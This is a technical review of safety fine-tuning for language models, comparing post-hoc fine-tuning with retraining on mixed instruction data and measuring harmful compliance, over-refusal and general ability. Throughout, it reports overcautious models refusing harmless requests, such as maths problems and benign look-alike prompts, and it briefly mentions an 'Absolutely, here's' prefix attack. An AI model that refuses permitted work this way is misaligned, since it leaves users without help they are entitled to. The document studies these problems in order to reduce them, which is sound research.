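# Safety Fine-Tuning or Retraining on Mixed Instruction Data: Effects on Harmlessness and Helpfulness

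## Instruction tuning, safety data and the two ways of combining them

Safety fine-tuning is additional training that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. A developer whose model already follows instructions can do this in two ways. One is to train the finished model a little further on safety examples. The other is to go back to the model as it was before it learned to follow instructions, and repeat that stage with safety examples added to the data. Both methods use the same kind of example and can use the same training objective, but they start from different models and usually mix different amounts of ordinary data with the safety examples.

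### From pretraining to instruction tuning

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result can continue a passage but has no settled habit of answering: given a question, it may well produce more questions. Instruction tuning supplies the habit. It is further training on instructions and questions paired with the outputs a developer wants, as Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, describe it. For an instruction *x* and a written response *y* of *T* tokens, the model minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the response:

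$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *p* for the probability the model gives to each token of the written response, given the instruction and the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if the probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Training takes a batch of examples, averages their losses, adjusts the weights slightly to lower that average, and moves on to the next batch. Each adjustment is a step, and a full pass through the data is an epoch.

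The formula is the same for refusals and for answers that comply. A safety example is just another pair, in which *x* is a harmful request, such as one for a guide to burglary, and *y* is an apology and a refusal. Whether the model refuses therefore depends on the data, and general instruction data consist almost entirely of requests that are fulfilled. The model has already acquired a good deal of harmful knowledge in pretraining, and instruction tuning makes it available on request. Bianchi and colleagues read the answers that one such model, Meta's LLaMA tuned on the general-purpose Alpaca dataset, gave to 50 malicious instructions, and judged 44 of them unsafe. Some general datasets contain a little safety data by accident. For example, models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, learn some of ChatGPT's refusals.

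### The two procedures

Instruction tuning starts from weights θ₀ and trains on a general dataset *G* to produce weights θ₁. The developer also has a set of safety data, *S*.

Post-hoc safety fine-tuning runs as follows:

1. Load the finished weights θ₁.
2. Assemble *S*, optionally with a set *R* of general examples.
3. Train for (size of *S* + size of *R*) × epochs ÷ batch size steps, usually a small number.
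4. Keep the result, which is θ₁ moved a short distance.

Mixed retraining runs differently from the first line on:

1. Load the earlier weights θ₀ and set θ₁ aside.
2. Combine all of *G* with *S* and shuffle.
3. Train for (size of *G* + size of *S*) × epochs ÷ batch size steps, normally with the original settings.
4. Keep the result, a new instruction-tuned model that learned to comply and to refuse in the same run.

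Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) applied both procedures to models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA-1.5, in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Their safety set has about 3,000 examples, a third of which are harmless questions with ordinary answers. The original instruction data for LLaVA-1.5 has 665,000 examples, according to *MLLM-DataEngine* (2026). The standard recipe, which *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reproduces, is one epoch in batches of 128. The step and batch figures below are calculated from these numbers.

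| | Post-hoc fine-tuning | Mixed retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | finished LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 before instruction tuning |
| Examples from the safety set | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| General examples | 5,000 | about 665,000 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 |
| Steps at batch size 128 | about 190 | about 5,200 |
| Safety-set examples per batch | about 48 | fewer than 1 |

Post-hoc fine-tuning takes far less compute than repeating instruction tuning. Zong and colleagues' post-hoc run on the 7-billion-parameter model took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors, or fewer than two processor-hours. Instruction tuning for the same model in *MLLM-DataEngine* took about 20 hours on eight A100s, or 160 processor-hours. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different training methods, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The gap applies only to models that have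 already been instruction-tuned. A developer who has yet to run instruction tuning can include the 3,000 examples for about two dozen extra steps.

Lack of access to the original training data can rule out retraining, whatever it would cost. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) emphasises that LLaVA-1.5 uses public datasets and is fully reproducible, so outsiders can retrain it. Many models come as weights without data. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found no public details of the training data behind Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models then widely used. Someone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it post hoc but cannot repeat its instruction tuning.

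How closely post-hoc tuning resembles mixed retraining depends on the size of *R*, the set of earlier training examples, or substitutes for them, included in the later stage. Including such examples is usually called replay. When *R* is empty, the post-hoc run trains the finished model on safety data alone. As *R* approaches the size of *G*, the run uses nearly the same mixture as mixed retraining and nearly as much computation, but it still starts from a model that has already been trained once on *G*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that replay can reduce the loss of general ability, but that it adds computation and requires the developer to tune a replay ratio.

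The term "mixed" means different things in different papers. Zong and colleagues use "mixed fine-tuning" for mixed retraining. Sun and colleagues report a "Data Mixing" baseline for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but they start from the finished instruction-tuned models, which places the method at the post-hoc end. Bianchi and colleagues use "Mixed" for a safety set made half of questions and half of commands. The starting weights and the safety share (safety examples as a fraction of all examples in the run) identify a procedure much more reliably than its name does.

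### What a batch contains

The amount of surrounding data affects how often safety examples appear in training. In one smaller run, Bianchi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to 20,000 general ones, so safety examples made up 2.4% of the data. At that share, a shuffled batch of 128 contains about three safety examples on average, and roughly one batch in 24 contains none. Four epochs at this batch size take about 640 steps.

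Now suppose the developer trains the finished model on the same 500 examples alone, again for four epochs. The model sees each safety example as often as before, but the run lasts only sixteen steps and safety examples fill every batch.

Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss of the batch. In the first run, a change that made the model refuse everything would lower the loss on three examples and raise it on the other 125, so training favours changes that help the model distinguish the two kinds of request. In the second run, if every target is a refusal, the loss doesn't penalize refusing harmless requests. Only the habits already in the starting weights and the shortness of the run limit such refusals. Replay restores the penalty by mixing in general examples, and the penalty grows as more are added. With 5,000 general examples beside the 500 safety examples,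 a batch holds about twelve safety examples.

Experiments on both post-hoc fine-tuning and mixed retraining repeatedly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains only a small correction to some of them, expressed as the product of two narrow matrices. This greatly reduces the memory needed for training. LoRA does not restrict the choice of starting point or data, so it works with either procedure.

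Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. For a harmful request, the preferred response is typically the refusal. Developers often run DPO as a separate stage after supervised training, as Sun and colleagues did in one of their pipelines.

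### Three outcomes

The first outcome is the harmful-compliance rate, the fraction of harmful test requests that the model carries out. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the test uses only plain requests. A common test set is AdvBench, which has about 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime.

A model that refuses every request scores a perfect zero on this measure. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The second outcome is therefore the over-refusal rate, the fraction of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Over-refusal is also called exaggerated safety or false refusal.

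Ordinary prompts seldom provoke false refusals, so researchers write safe test prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 of them in ten types, such as words with a second, violent meaning ("kill a Python process") and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts ("kill a person") to expose models that comply with everything. In 2023 the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully complied with none of the unsafe ones. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, without a system prompt, refused almost none of the safe prompts and complied with most of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" rather than to the sentence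 around it.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger and harder replacement for XSTest, reporting that Llama 3 could already answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one as harmless prompts that still looked suspicious. The benchmark includes 80,000 of these rewritten prompts, all judged safe by a majority of three other models, and 600 harmful prompts as a check. A hard subset of about 1,000 contains only safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused. This selection raises refusal rates, though they still vary widely between models. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard subset, while Llama 3.1 70B refused only 3%. Over-refusal rates should therefore be reported with the name of the test, since results from OR-Bench's hard subset are not comparable with those from XSTest.

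Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A drop in compliance with harmful prompts therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether a model has become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just refuses more of both.

The third outcome is general ability, which researchers measure with tests that have no safety content, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check were followed) and AlpacaEval (a model judges which of two answers is better). The alignment tax is the drop in score after safety training. These tests are a poor substitute for an over-refusal test because few of their questions look dangerous enough to trigger a refusal.

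### Counting refusals

Both refusal measures need a way to decide whether a response is a refusal. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the usual options: a list of key phrases, a classifier trained for the task, or a general-purpose language model acting as judge. All three are less reliable on partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two human annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but on only 49% of partial refusals. Some researchers settle such cases by rule. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the actionable details. Counting partial refusals as refusals raises Llama 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 38% to almost 60%.

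Keyword matching looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and typically counts everything else as compliance. It can mistake compliance for refusal, as when it marked GPT-4's answer to a question about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer opened with condolences. It also misses refusals in unfamiliar wording. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, human readers found that the Mistral model at least partly refused 36%, while keyword matching found 7.5%. Cui and colleagues found that keyword matching differed from GPT-4's verdicts by only one or two percentage points on two models they checked, so the size of the error depends heavily on how a particular model phrases its refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared keyword matching with human consensus on a wider sample of 200 responses from 32 models and found that it caught only 56.4% of the refusals. A classifier trained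 to recognise refusals agreed with the humans on 90% of all responses, compared with 77.5% for keyword matching.

Model judges handle varied wording better but make their own errors. GPT-4 labelled 85% of Llama 2's answers to the unsafe XSTest prompts as refusals, while human readers labelled 99.5% as full refusals. Taken at face value, GPT-4's labels would imply a 15% harmful-compliance rate for a model that never fully complied. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judge models pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one. Nine judges favoured the apologetic version as safer, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that common judges did little better than chance against human labels and tended to overstate harmful compliance. However, its sample was difficult to judge because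 it included only responses that an automatic judge had already marked harmful, mostly responses to deliberate attacks.

These errors matter for safety fine-tuning because safety data often teach a model to open with a stock apology. Keyword lists include that phrase and many judges score it favorably, so either method could overstate the safety of a model trained this way. Zong and colleagues scored their models with both keywords and Llama-Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text. On plain AdvBench requests, the two scores differed by no more than about three points for most of their safety-trained models. But for one retrained 7-billion-parameter model, the harmful-compliance rate was 0.19% by keywords and 10% by Llama-Guard.

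## Fine-tuning a finished model on safety data, with and without ordinary instructions

Fine-tuning a finished model on a few hundred refusals is usually enough to make it decline harmful requests, but if the training data contains nothing else, the model usually declines many harmless requests too. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports 30 such LoRA runs, one for each combination of six models and five categories of harm, each with about 700 training examples. The resulting models refused 93–100% of harmful requests but also 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones, and all but one of the 30 refused at least 30% of the harmless requests.

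Models fine-tuned only on harmful prompts can refuse even harmless requests that don't look dangerous. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained this way refused 32–36% of plain harmless prompts. The rate was 14–17% when the training data also included an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) found the same pattern in a task where the model decides which instructions in external documents to follow. Qwen3-4B rejected harmful instructions best when trained on them alone, but this training destroyed its compliance with harmless ones.

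### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Suppose a training example asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents, and the target is a refusal. Many changes to the weights would make that refusal more likely. Some would make the model more likely to refuse requests about theft. Others would make it more likely to refuse requests that mention filing cabinets or include the phrase "explain the steps", or to refuse any request at all. A training step combines all of these changes because they all lower the loss, and a safety-only run has no ordinary examples to reverse the ones that make the model refuse harmless requests.

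A simplified model makes it possible to calculate how far refusal spreads. Treat each response as a choice between refusing and complying, settled by its first token, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model refuses request *x*. The log-odds of refusing are *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). One training step on a harmful request *h*, with a refusal as the target, changes the log-odds for another request *x* by roughly

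$$\Delta z(x) \approx \eta \, K(x,h)\,\bigl(1-p(h)\bigr)$$

Here η is the learning rate. *K* measures how similar the two requests are inside the model, that is, how much the weight changes that raise refusal of one also raise refusal of the other. The last factor shrinks to zero as the model learns to refuse *h*. This is a two-outcome version of the formula that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain over-refusal. Whenever *K* is positive, the step makes the model more likely to refuse *x*, and a run made only of refusals has no term with the opposite sign to offset this.

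If training raises a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 5% to 99%, the odds of refusal rise from 1 to 19 to 99 to 1, a factor of 1,881. If similarity stays constant during the run, training multiplies the odds of refusing a request with similarity 0.8 by 1,881 to the power 0.8. The similarities and starting probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Request | Similarity to the training requests | Refusal probability before | Odds multiplied by | Refusal probability after |
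|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 5% | 1,881 | 99% |
| Harmless look-alike | 0.8 | 1% | 416 | 81% |
| Plain harmless question | 0.3 | 0.1% | 10 | 1% |

How often the model ends up refusing the look-alike depends heavily on its starting probability of refusal, and also on the length of the run. If the model had refused the look-alike only 0.1% of the time beforehand, it would end at 29% instead of 81%. Training longer, until the model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, raises refusal of those requests by less than one percentage point but raises refusal of the look-alike from 81% to 96%.

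Measurements support the central assumption. Lu and colleagues tracked similarity during safety training for 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless look-alikes from XSTest, along with 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and hardly changed. Standard fine-tuning therefore made the model refuse both kinds of prompt more often without making it much better at telling them apart.

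Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the spread on requests built from the training data. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request, so that the burglary of the filing cabinet became a question about retrieving documents from one "legally and securely". An uncensored version of Llama 3, altered to refuse very little, refused 3.6% of these rewrites before safety training and all of them after a safety-only run. In a second experiment, on Llama 2, the researchers loosened the rewrites step by step until they had little in common with the originals. Refusals fell from 95% on the closest rewrites to 62% on the loosest, which is consistent with the formula.

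The same formula shows what ordinary examples do. When the target for a general request *g* is a helpful answer, a training step changes the log-odds for *x* by

$$\Delta z(x) \approx -\eta \, K(x,g)\,p(g)$$

The sign is now negative, but the size depends on *p*(*g*), the probability that the model would have refused the general request, which is close to zero at the start of a run. With the numbers in the table, a harmful example pushes toward refusal with a force of 0.95, and a plain question pushes against it with a force of 0.001. General data therefore have little effect until the model has begun to refuse general requests. Lu and colleagues observed something similar when they trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and only 1,000 refusals. The probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form still reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of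 the run.

Ordinary instruction examples also prevent needless refusals only on requests that resemble them. A dataset of recipes and summaries works well for requests for recipes and summaries, but less well for a question about how to kill a Python process.

### Adding 5,000 ordinary examples

Zong and colleagues tested the effect of adding general data when fine-tuning the finished LLaVA-1.5-7B on their safety set, VLGuard. They used VLGuard alone, with 5,000 examples from LLaVA's original instruction data, and with 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca.

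| Training data | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests about safe images answered | Average on two image-question tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.2% | 26.5% | 87.5% | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 61.6 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 original | 80.8% | 6.0% | 0.9% | 62.8 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 Alpaca | 81.1% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 61.5 |

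Fine-tuning on safety data alone cut the number of harmless prompts the model answered from 228 of 250 to 104. The average score on the image-question tests did not change, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the drop.

The harmless third of VLGuard helps explain the contrast. It pairs questions about images with ordinary answers, so the loss penalised refusing harmless image questions, and performance on such questions held up. XSTest contains only text, and nothing in the safety-only run penalised refusing harmless text-only questions.

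Adding either set of 5,000 general examples restored about 100 of the lost answers, but not the original rate. It also made the model slightly less safe. The model answered 12 or 17 of the 200 harmful XSTest prompts, depending on the set, while the safety-only version had answered none. Zong and colleagues describe these as LoRA runs, but the figures for the run with original data match their full fine-tuning result. The corresponding LoRA model answered 77.2% of the harmless prompts. The difference between the two results is small compared with the drop to 41.6%.

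The gap between the original data and Alpaca is 0.3 percentage points, less than one prompt in 250. The general data therefore did not have to come from the model's own training set to reduce false refusals of text prompts, which helps anyone working with a model whose instruction data are unpublished. The two sources may still differ in other respects. The image-question average was 1.4 points higher with the original data, which include images, than with Alpaca, which has none, though with one run of each, that could be chance.

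Zong and colleagues also held the general data constant and varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000. A small number was enough to stop the model from complying with plain harmful requests. Adding more mainly helped against an attack that appends an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", and the model continued to answer most harmless XSTest prompts.

### Where ordinary examples fall short

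Xue and colleagues got a much worse result from Alpaca. They used around 22,000 of its examples, more than four times as many as Zong and colleagues, alongside refusals to harmful requests. The uncensored Llama 3 then refused 57% of the ordinary chat requests in a test called Koala, up from 5%. It also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, up from none, and nearly all of OR-Bench's hard subset. An uncensored Qwen 2.5 did somewhat better but still refused 30% of the maths problems. Replacing Alpaca with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests cut maths refusals to 1% or less on both models.

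The OR-Bench prompts are harder than XSTest, which may account for some of this disagreement but cannot explain refusals of arithmetic. A more likely reason is that the starting models differed. LLaVA-1.5 already refused about 94% of plain harmful text requests before its safety run, so the run had little to change on text. The uncensored models complied with 78–91% of harmful requests and needed a far larger push towards refusal. In the formula above, a larger push on harmful requests also has a larger effect on everything similar. Nobody has tested this explanation by training both kinds of starting model with the same recipe.

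The weighting of the two datasets may also matter. Xue and colleagues' loss multiplies the safety examples by a coefficient α and the harmless ones by 1 − α, so the number of examples alone does not determine how much each set influences the model. Even with α at 0.2, which favours the harmless examples, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 71% of the closest harmless rewrites.

A model can also continue to associate particular words with refusing after training on a very large amount of general data. *Safety Mirage* (2025) examined the version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had retrained on VLGuard together with the full original dataset, which has hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples. Changing the first word of a harmless question from "What" to "Share" could still be enough to trigger a refusal.

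### Varying the amount: the Manacá experiments

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* how they found a workable data mixture for a small Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. They had already tuned the model on 291,223 instruction examples, but it refused only about 1–3% of harmful test requests.

They first tried DPO three times across two generations of the model, and it failed each time. In the most instructive attempt, each training pair set a refusal against a harmful answer that the model itself had written. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusal higher in practically every pair, with a reward margin of 1.03. DPO's reward is the change in a response's log-probability multiplied by a constant, here 0.1, so this margin means refusals had become about 30,000 times more likely relative to the harmful answers. The model still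 refused none of 16 new harmful requests. If the odds of a refusal start at one in a billion, multiplying them by 30,000 still leaves them negligible.

Supervised training on refusals did work. The developers used LoRA for three epochs and tried three mixtures of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general data. They tested each on 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

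| Recipe | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | General share | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 | 17 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 48.7% | 14 | 8 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 | 4 |

To improve safety in v2, the developers increased the number of harmful prompts from 50 to 465 but kept the number of general examples at 200. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. In v3 they restored the general share. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so v4 added more examples of such requests with helpful answers. Over-refusal halved again while the general share stayed the same, which suggests that the added examples helped in a way the general data had not.

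Menezes and colleagues then trained six separate models on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, changing only the amount of general data. The example counts in the second column are calculated from the shares.

| General share | General examples | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | 16 | 11 (32.4%) |
| 20% | about 450 | 16 | between 5 and 11 |
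| 30% | about 780 | 16 | 5 (14.7%) |
| 40% | about 1,210 | 15 | 3 (8.8%) |
| 50% | about 1,820 | 14 | 2 (5.9%) |
| 60% | about 2,730 | 15 | 4 (11.8%) |

They describe 40–50% as the best range and recommend 40%. The fall in over-refusal between 10% and 50% is probably real, because the 95% confidence intervals for those two points (19–49% and 2–19%) barely touch and the decline between them is steady. The other changes are based on very few prompts. The apparent rise at 60% is two extra refusals. The loss of safety from 40% onwards is one or two requests out of 16, and the confidence interval for 14 out of 16 is 64–97%.

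Menezes and colleagues trained only one model at each point in their scan, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Their v4 model gives a rough idea. Its recipe is almost identical to that of the 50% model, with 1,700 general examples instead of about 1,820, but it refused four harmless requests and the 50% model refused two. The difference between the 50% and 60% models is the same size.

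The scan varies the length of training as well as the mixture. Every run trains on the same refusals for three epochs, so adding general data makes the run longer, and the 60% run is more than twice as long as the 10% run. Some of the improvement could come from the total number of ordinary instructions rather than their share. The developers call the 40–50% range exploratory and plan to repeat the scan with 150–300 prompts per point. They do not know whether the range holds for models of other sizes.

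They tested v4, the released version, on larger sets of requests. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests (confidence interval 94.1–98.7%). They read the six responses that their automatic check had not counted as refusals and found only one real case of harmful compliance. Four of the others were refusals in unexpected wording. V4 also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests (interval 5.8–14.3%). The best of four other Portuguese models, Tucano2-qwen, refused the same number of harmless requests but only 70.6% of the harmful ones.

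Instruction following got worse after the safety stage. The share of prompts on which the model met every formatting requirement, in a Portuguese version of IFEval, fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. All the published scores for this test are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that it has 36 prompts. If so, the drop amounts to two prompts. Text classification scores were unchanged, and scores on three school and professional exams were near chance before and after. The score on a conversation benchmark rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.67 out of 10, but the benchmark includes a safety category in which the model gained more than four points. The judge model, Claude, declined to score two of that category's six questions for any model.

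### Other measurements of the mixture

Larger tests confirm that the mixture strongly affects over-refusal. The clearest sweep comes from an earlier stage of training, before any instruction tuning. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) continued training the pretrained Qwen3-4B on written-out reasoning about harmful and harmless prompts. They changed only the share of unsafe prompts and kept the total amount of data constant, which avoids the problem of unequal run lengths.

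| Unsafe prompts in the data | Harmful-compliance rate (average of three tests) | XSTest over-refusal rate | General ability (average of three tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 88.0% | 45.0 |

Most of the safety gain came from raising the share of unsafe prompts to 25%. Raising it further to 75% reduced harmful compliance by less than four more points and increased over-refusal by 25 points. Removing the remaining harmless prompts did by far the most damage, as over-refusal jumped to 88% and general ability, which had barely changed until then, collapsed. The exact percentages may not apply to a finished model because this training starts from a pretrained one. A finished model has a stronger tendency to answer, and general ability did not fall in Zong and colleagues'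 safety-only run.

Two studies examine much smaller safety shares. In both, a finished chat model is fine-tuned on a task such as mathematics, with safety data mixed in so that it keeps refusing harmful requests. *DataRx* (2026) varied the safety share in a maths fine-tune of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models. Better safety generally came with more over-refusal on XSTest. A small number of examples from one safety dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced harmful compliance, but adding more sometimes increased it again. *DataRx* suggests that a narrow set of safety examples may make the model overfit to the particular risks those examples cover.

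*GR-SAP* (2026) found a similar reversal when it varied the safety share between 0% and 30% for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. A share of 10% was enough to preserve safety on every task. For OLMo 2 fine-tuned on maths problems, it cut the harmfulness score on a set of disguised harmful requests from 2.94% to 1.67%. For Llama 3 fine-tuned on the same problems, the score rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the safety share increased towards 30%. *GR-SAP* attributes the reversal to noise in the added data, which is synthetic. If that is right, the upper limit on the safety share depends on the quality of the safety examples.

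Even at the 60% end of Manacá's scan, refusals made up a third of the data, so the scan never reached the range where *GR-SAP* found its best results or the 25% that worked well for Zhao and colleagues. VLGuard's post-hoc run, with 5,000 general examples, was about one quarter refusals. The models also started from different points. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models already refused most harmful requests and only had to keep doing so, while Manacá had to learn to refuse almost from nothing. Fine-tuning a finished model on data ranging from a third refusals down to a few per cent, with several hundred test prompts at each share, would show whether Manacá's best range is a true optimum or just the edge of what its developers tried.

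## Retraining from the pretrained model on mixed instruction and safety data

Mixing a few hundred safety examples into instruction-tuning data can make a model much less likely to produce harmful content, even when those examples are only 2–5% of the data. Bianchi and colleagues found this in 2023 by training several models from their pretrained weights, each on the same general instructions but with a different number of safety examples. Later researchers still cite their results and reuse their data.

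### Making the safety data

At the time there was no open instruction-tuning dataset built for safety. The closest was Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, which contains conversations where hired workers tried to get harmful answers from a model. The questions were useful, but the models had no safety training and seldom refused, so many of their answers weren't useful. A related Anthropic dataset has similar problems. In one conversation, a person asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing from convenience stores.

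Training on such answers visibly affects models. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7B-Chat, whose training mixture includes the related dataset, often responded to malicious instructions by claiming not to understand the question. *DataRx* reports a worse result from fine-tuning finished chat models. Increasing the share of safety examples from the BeaverTails dataset made the models less safe, which *DataRx* attributes to noisy or low-quality examples.

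Bianchi and colleagues therefore kept the red-teaming questions and replaced the answers. They drew 2,000 questions at random, had GPT-3.5 write a safe response to each, and reviewed the responses, most of which were refusals, by hand. GPT-3.5 also rewrote every question as a command, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The rewriting was sometimes loose. One example given to GPT-3.5 turns a question about how to kill people into a request for a poem on the subject. The researchers acknowledge that some commands do not match their responses perfectly.

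### The dose experiment

The researchers drew 20,000 general instruction examples at random from a cleaned version of Alpaca and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, so safety data made up between 0.5% and 9.1% of each mixture. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures with LoRA for four epochs, using a batch size of 128.

Every 50 steps they measured the loss on 500 held-out examples from the mixture, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Nearly all of those examples were ordinary instructions, so this choice favoured good general answers over reliable refusals. The largest dose made the run only 10% longer, so training length can explain little of the difference between doses. This is an advantage over the Manacá scan, where run length varied much more.

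The harmful test prompts included 100 malicious commands, 178 requests for hateful arguments, 40 commands on controversial topics and 100 harmful questions. Another set contained requests for dangerous physical advice, such as explaining why putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution. The researchers scored the responses with OpenAI's moderation tool and with a model they had trained on human ratings of harmfulness from 0 to 4. Two of the researchers also compared responses from three of the models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one.

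Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The pattern was similar across all three models. In their abstract, Bianchi and colleagues describe the amount needed as "just 3% safety examples", or a few hundred demonstrations. The main plot shows average harmfulness scores by number of safety examples, so it doesn't show how often the models complied with harmful requests.

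LLaMA 7B showed no downward trend in general ability on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), PIQA (choosing which of two ways to do an everyday task would work), or AlpacaEval. For AlpacaEval, ChatGPT compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Test | No safety examples | Range across the six doses |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.16 | 76.88–77.25 |
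| OpenBookQA | 34.8 | 34.2–35.2 |
| PIQA | 79.65 | 79.33–79.76 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.17% | 30.83–34.17% |

Falcon's scores on the three multiple-choice tests changed just as little. Meta's developers had reached a similar conclusion from a larger experiment that varied the amount of safety data used to train Llama 2.

Adding more safety examples did make over-refusal worse. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", from an early version of XSTest, with ten prompts for each of five types. The LLaMA 7B model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of them. When the researchers compared answers to these prompts by hand, they often preferred those from the model trained without safety data.

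They suspect that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest. If so, the over-refusal may be due more to this safety set than to mixed retraining in general.

### Questions and commands

Bianchi and colleagues compared models trained on questions rewritten as commands with models trained on the original questions or on a half-and-half mixture of the two. The models trained on questions complied with harmful commands more often than those trained on commands. The models trained on the mixture were also relatively safe.

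They did not test why, but the general data may explain it. Alpaca consists mostly of commands, and nearly all of its responses comply. If every refusal in the training data follows a question, a model can fit the data by refusing harmful questions and carrying out every command, including harmful ones. Some protection did carry over to commands, since the question-trained models had low harmfulness scores, though not as low as the others. When even some of the safety examples are commands, a model that carries out every command no longer fits the data, which would explain why the mixture worked.

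The retrained LLaVA-1.5 that could start refusing when "What" became "Share" may have learned a shortcut of the same kind.

Phrasing affected even the LLaMA model trained without safety data. When the researchers asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, it tended to answer safely, but it complied when they told it to write an argument for the claim. A safety test of opinion questions would therefore make such a model look much safer than it is.

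### What the experiment leaves open

Because the general data stayed at 20,000 examples, the number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together. Either could have caused the fall in harmfulness or the rise in over-refusal. A developer with 200,000 general examples therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether to add 500 safety examples (the same number) or about 5,000 (the same share). Menezes and colleagues separated the two effects, but they started from a finished model.

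Bianchi and colleagues also did not fine-tune the finished Alpaca model on their safety data, so their results show that mixed retraining works, but not that it works better than post-hoc fine-tuning. Zong and colleagues trained models both ways on VLGuard, which allows that comparison.

The flat scores are weaker evidence of preserved general ability than they appear. In the three multiple-choice tests, the evaluation software compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse. AlpacaEval requires written answers, but with 300 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate near 32% is about plus or minus five points, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

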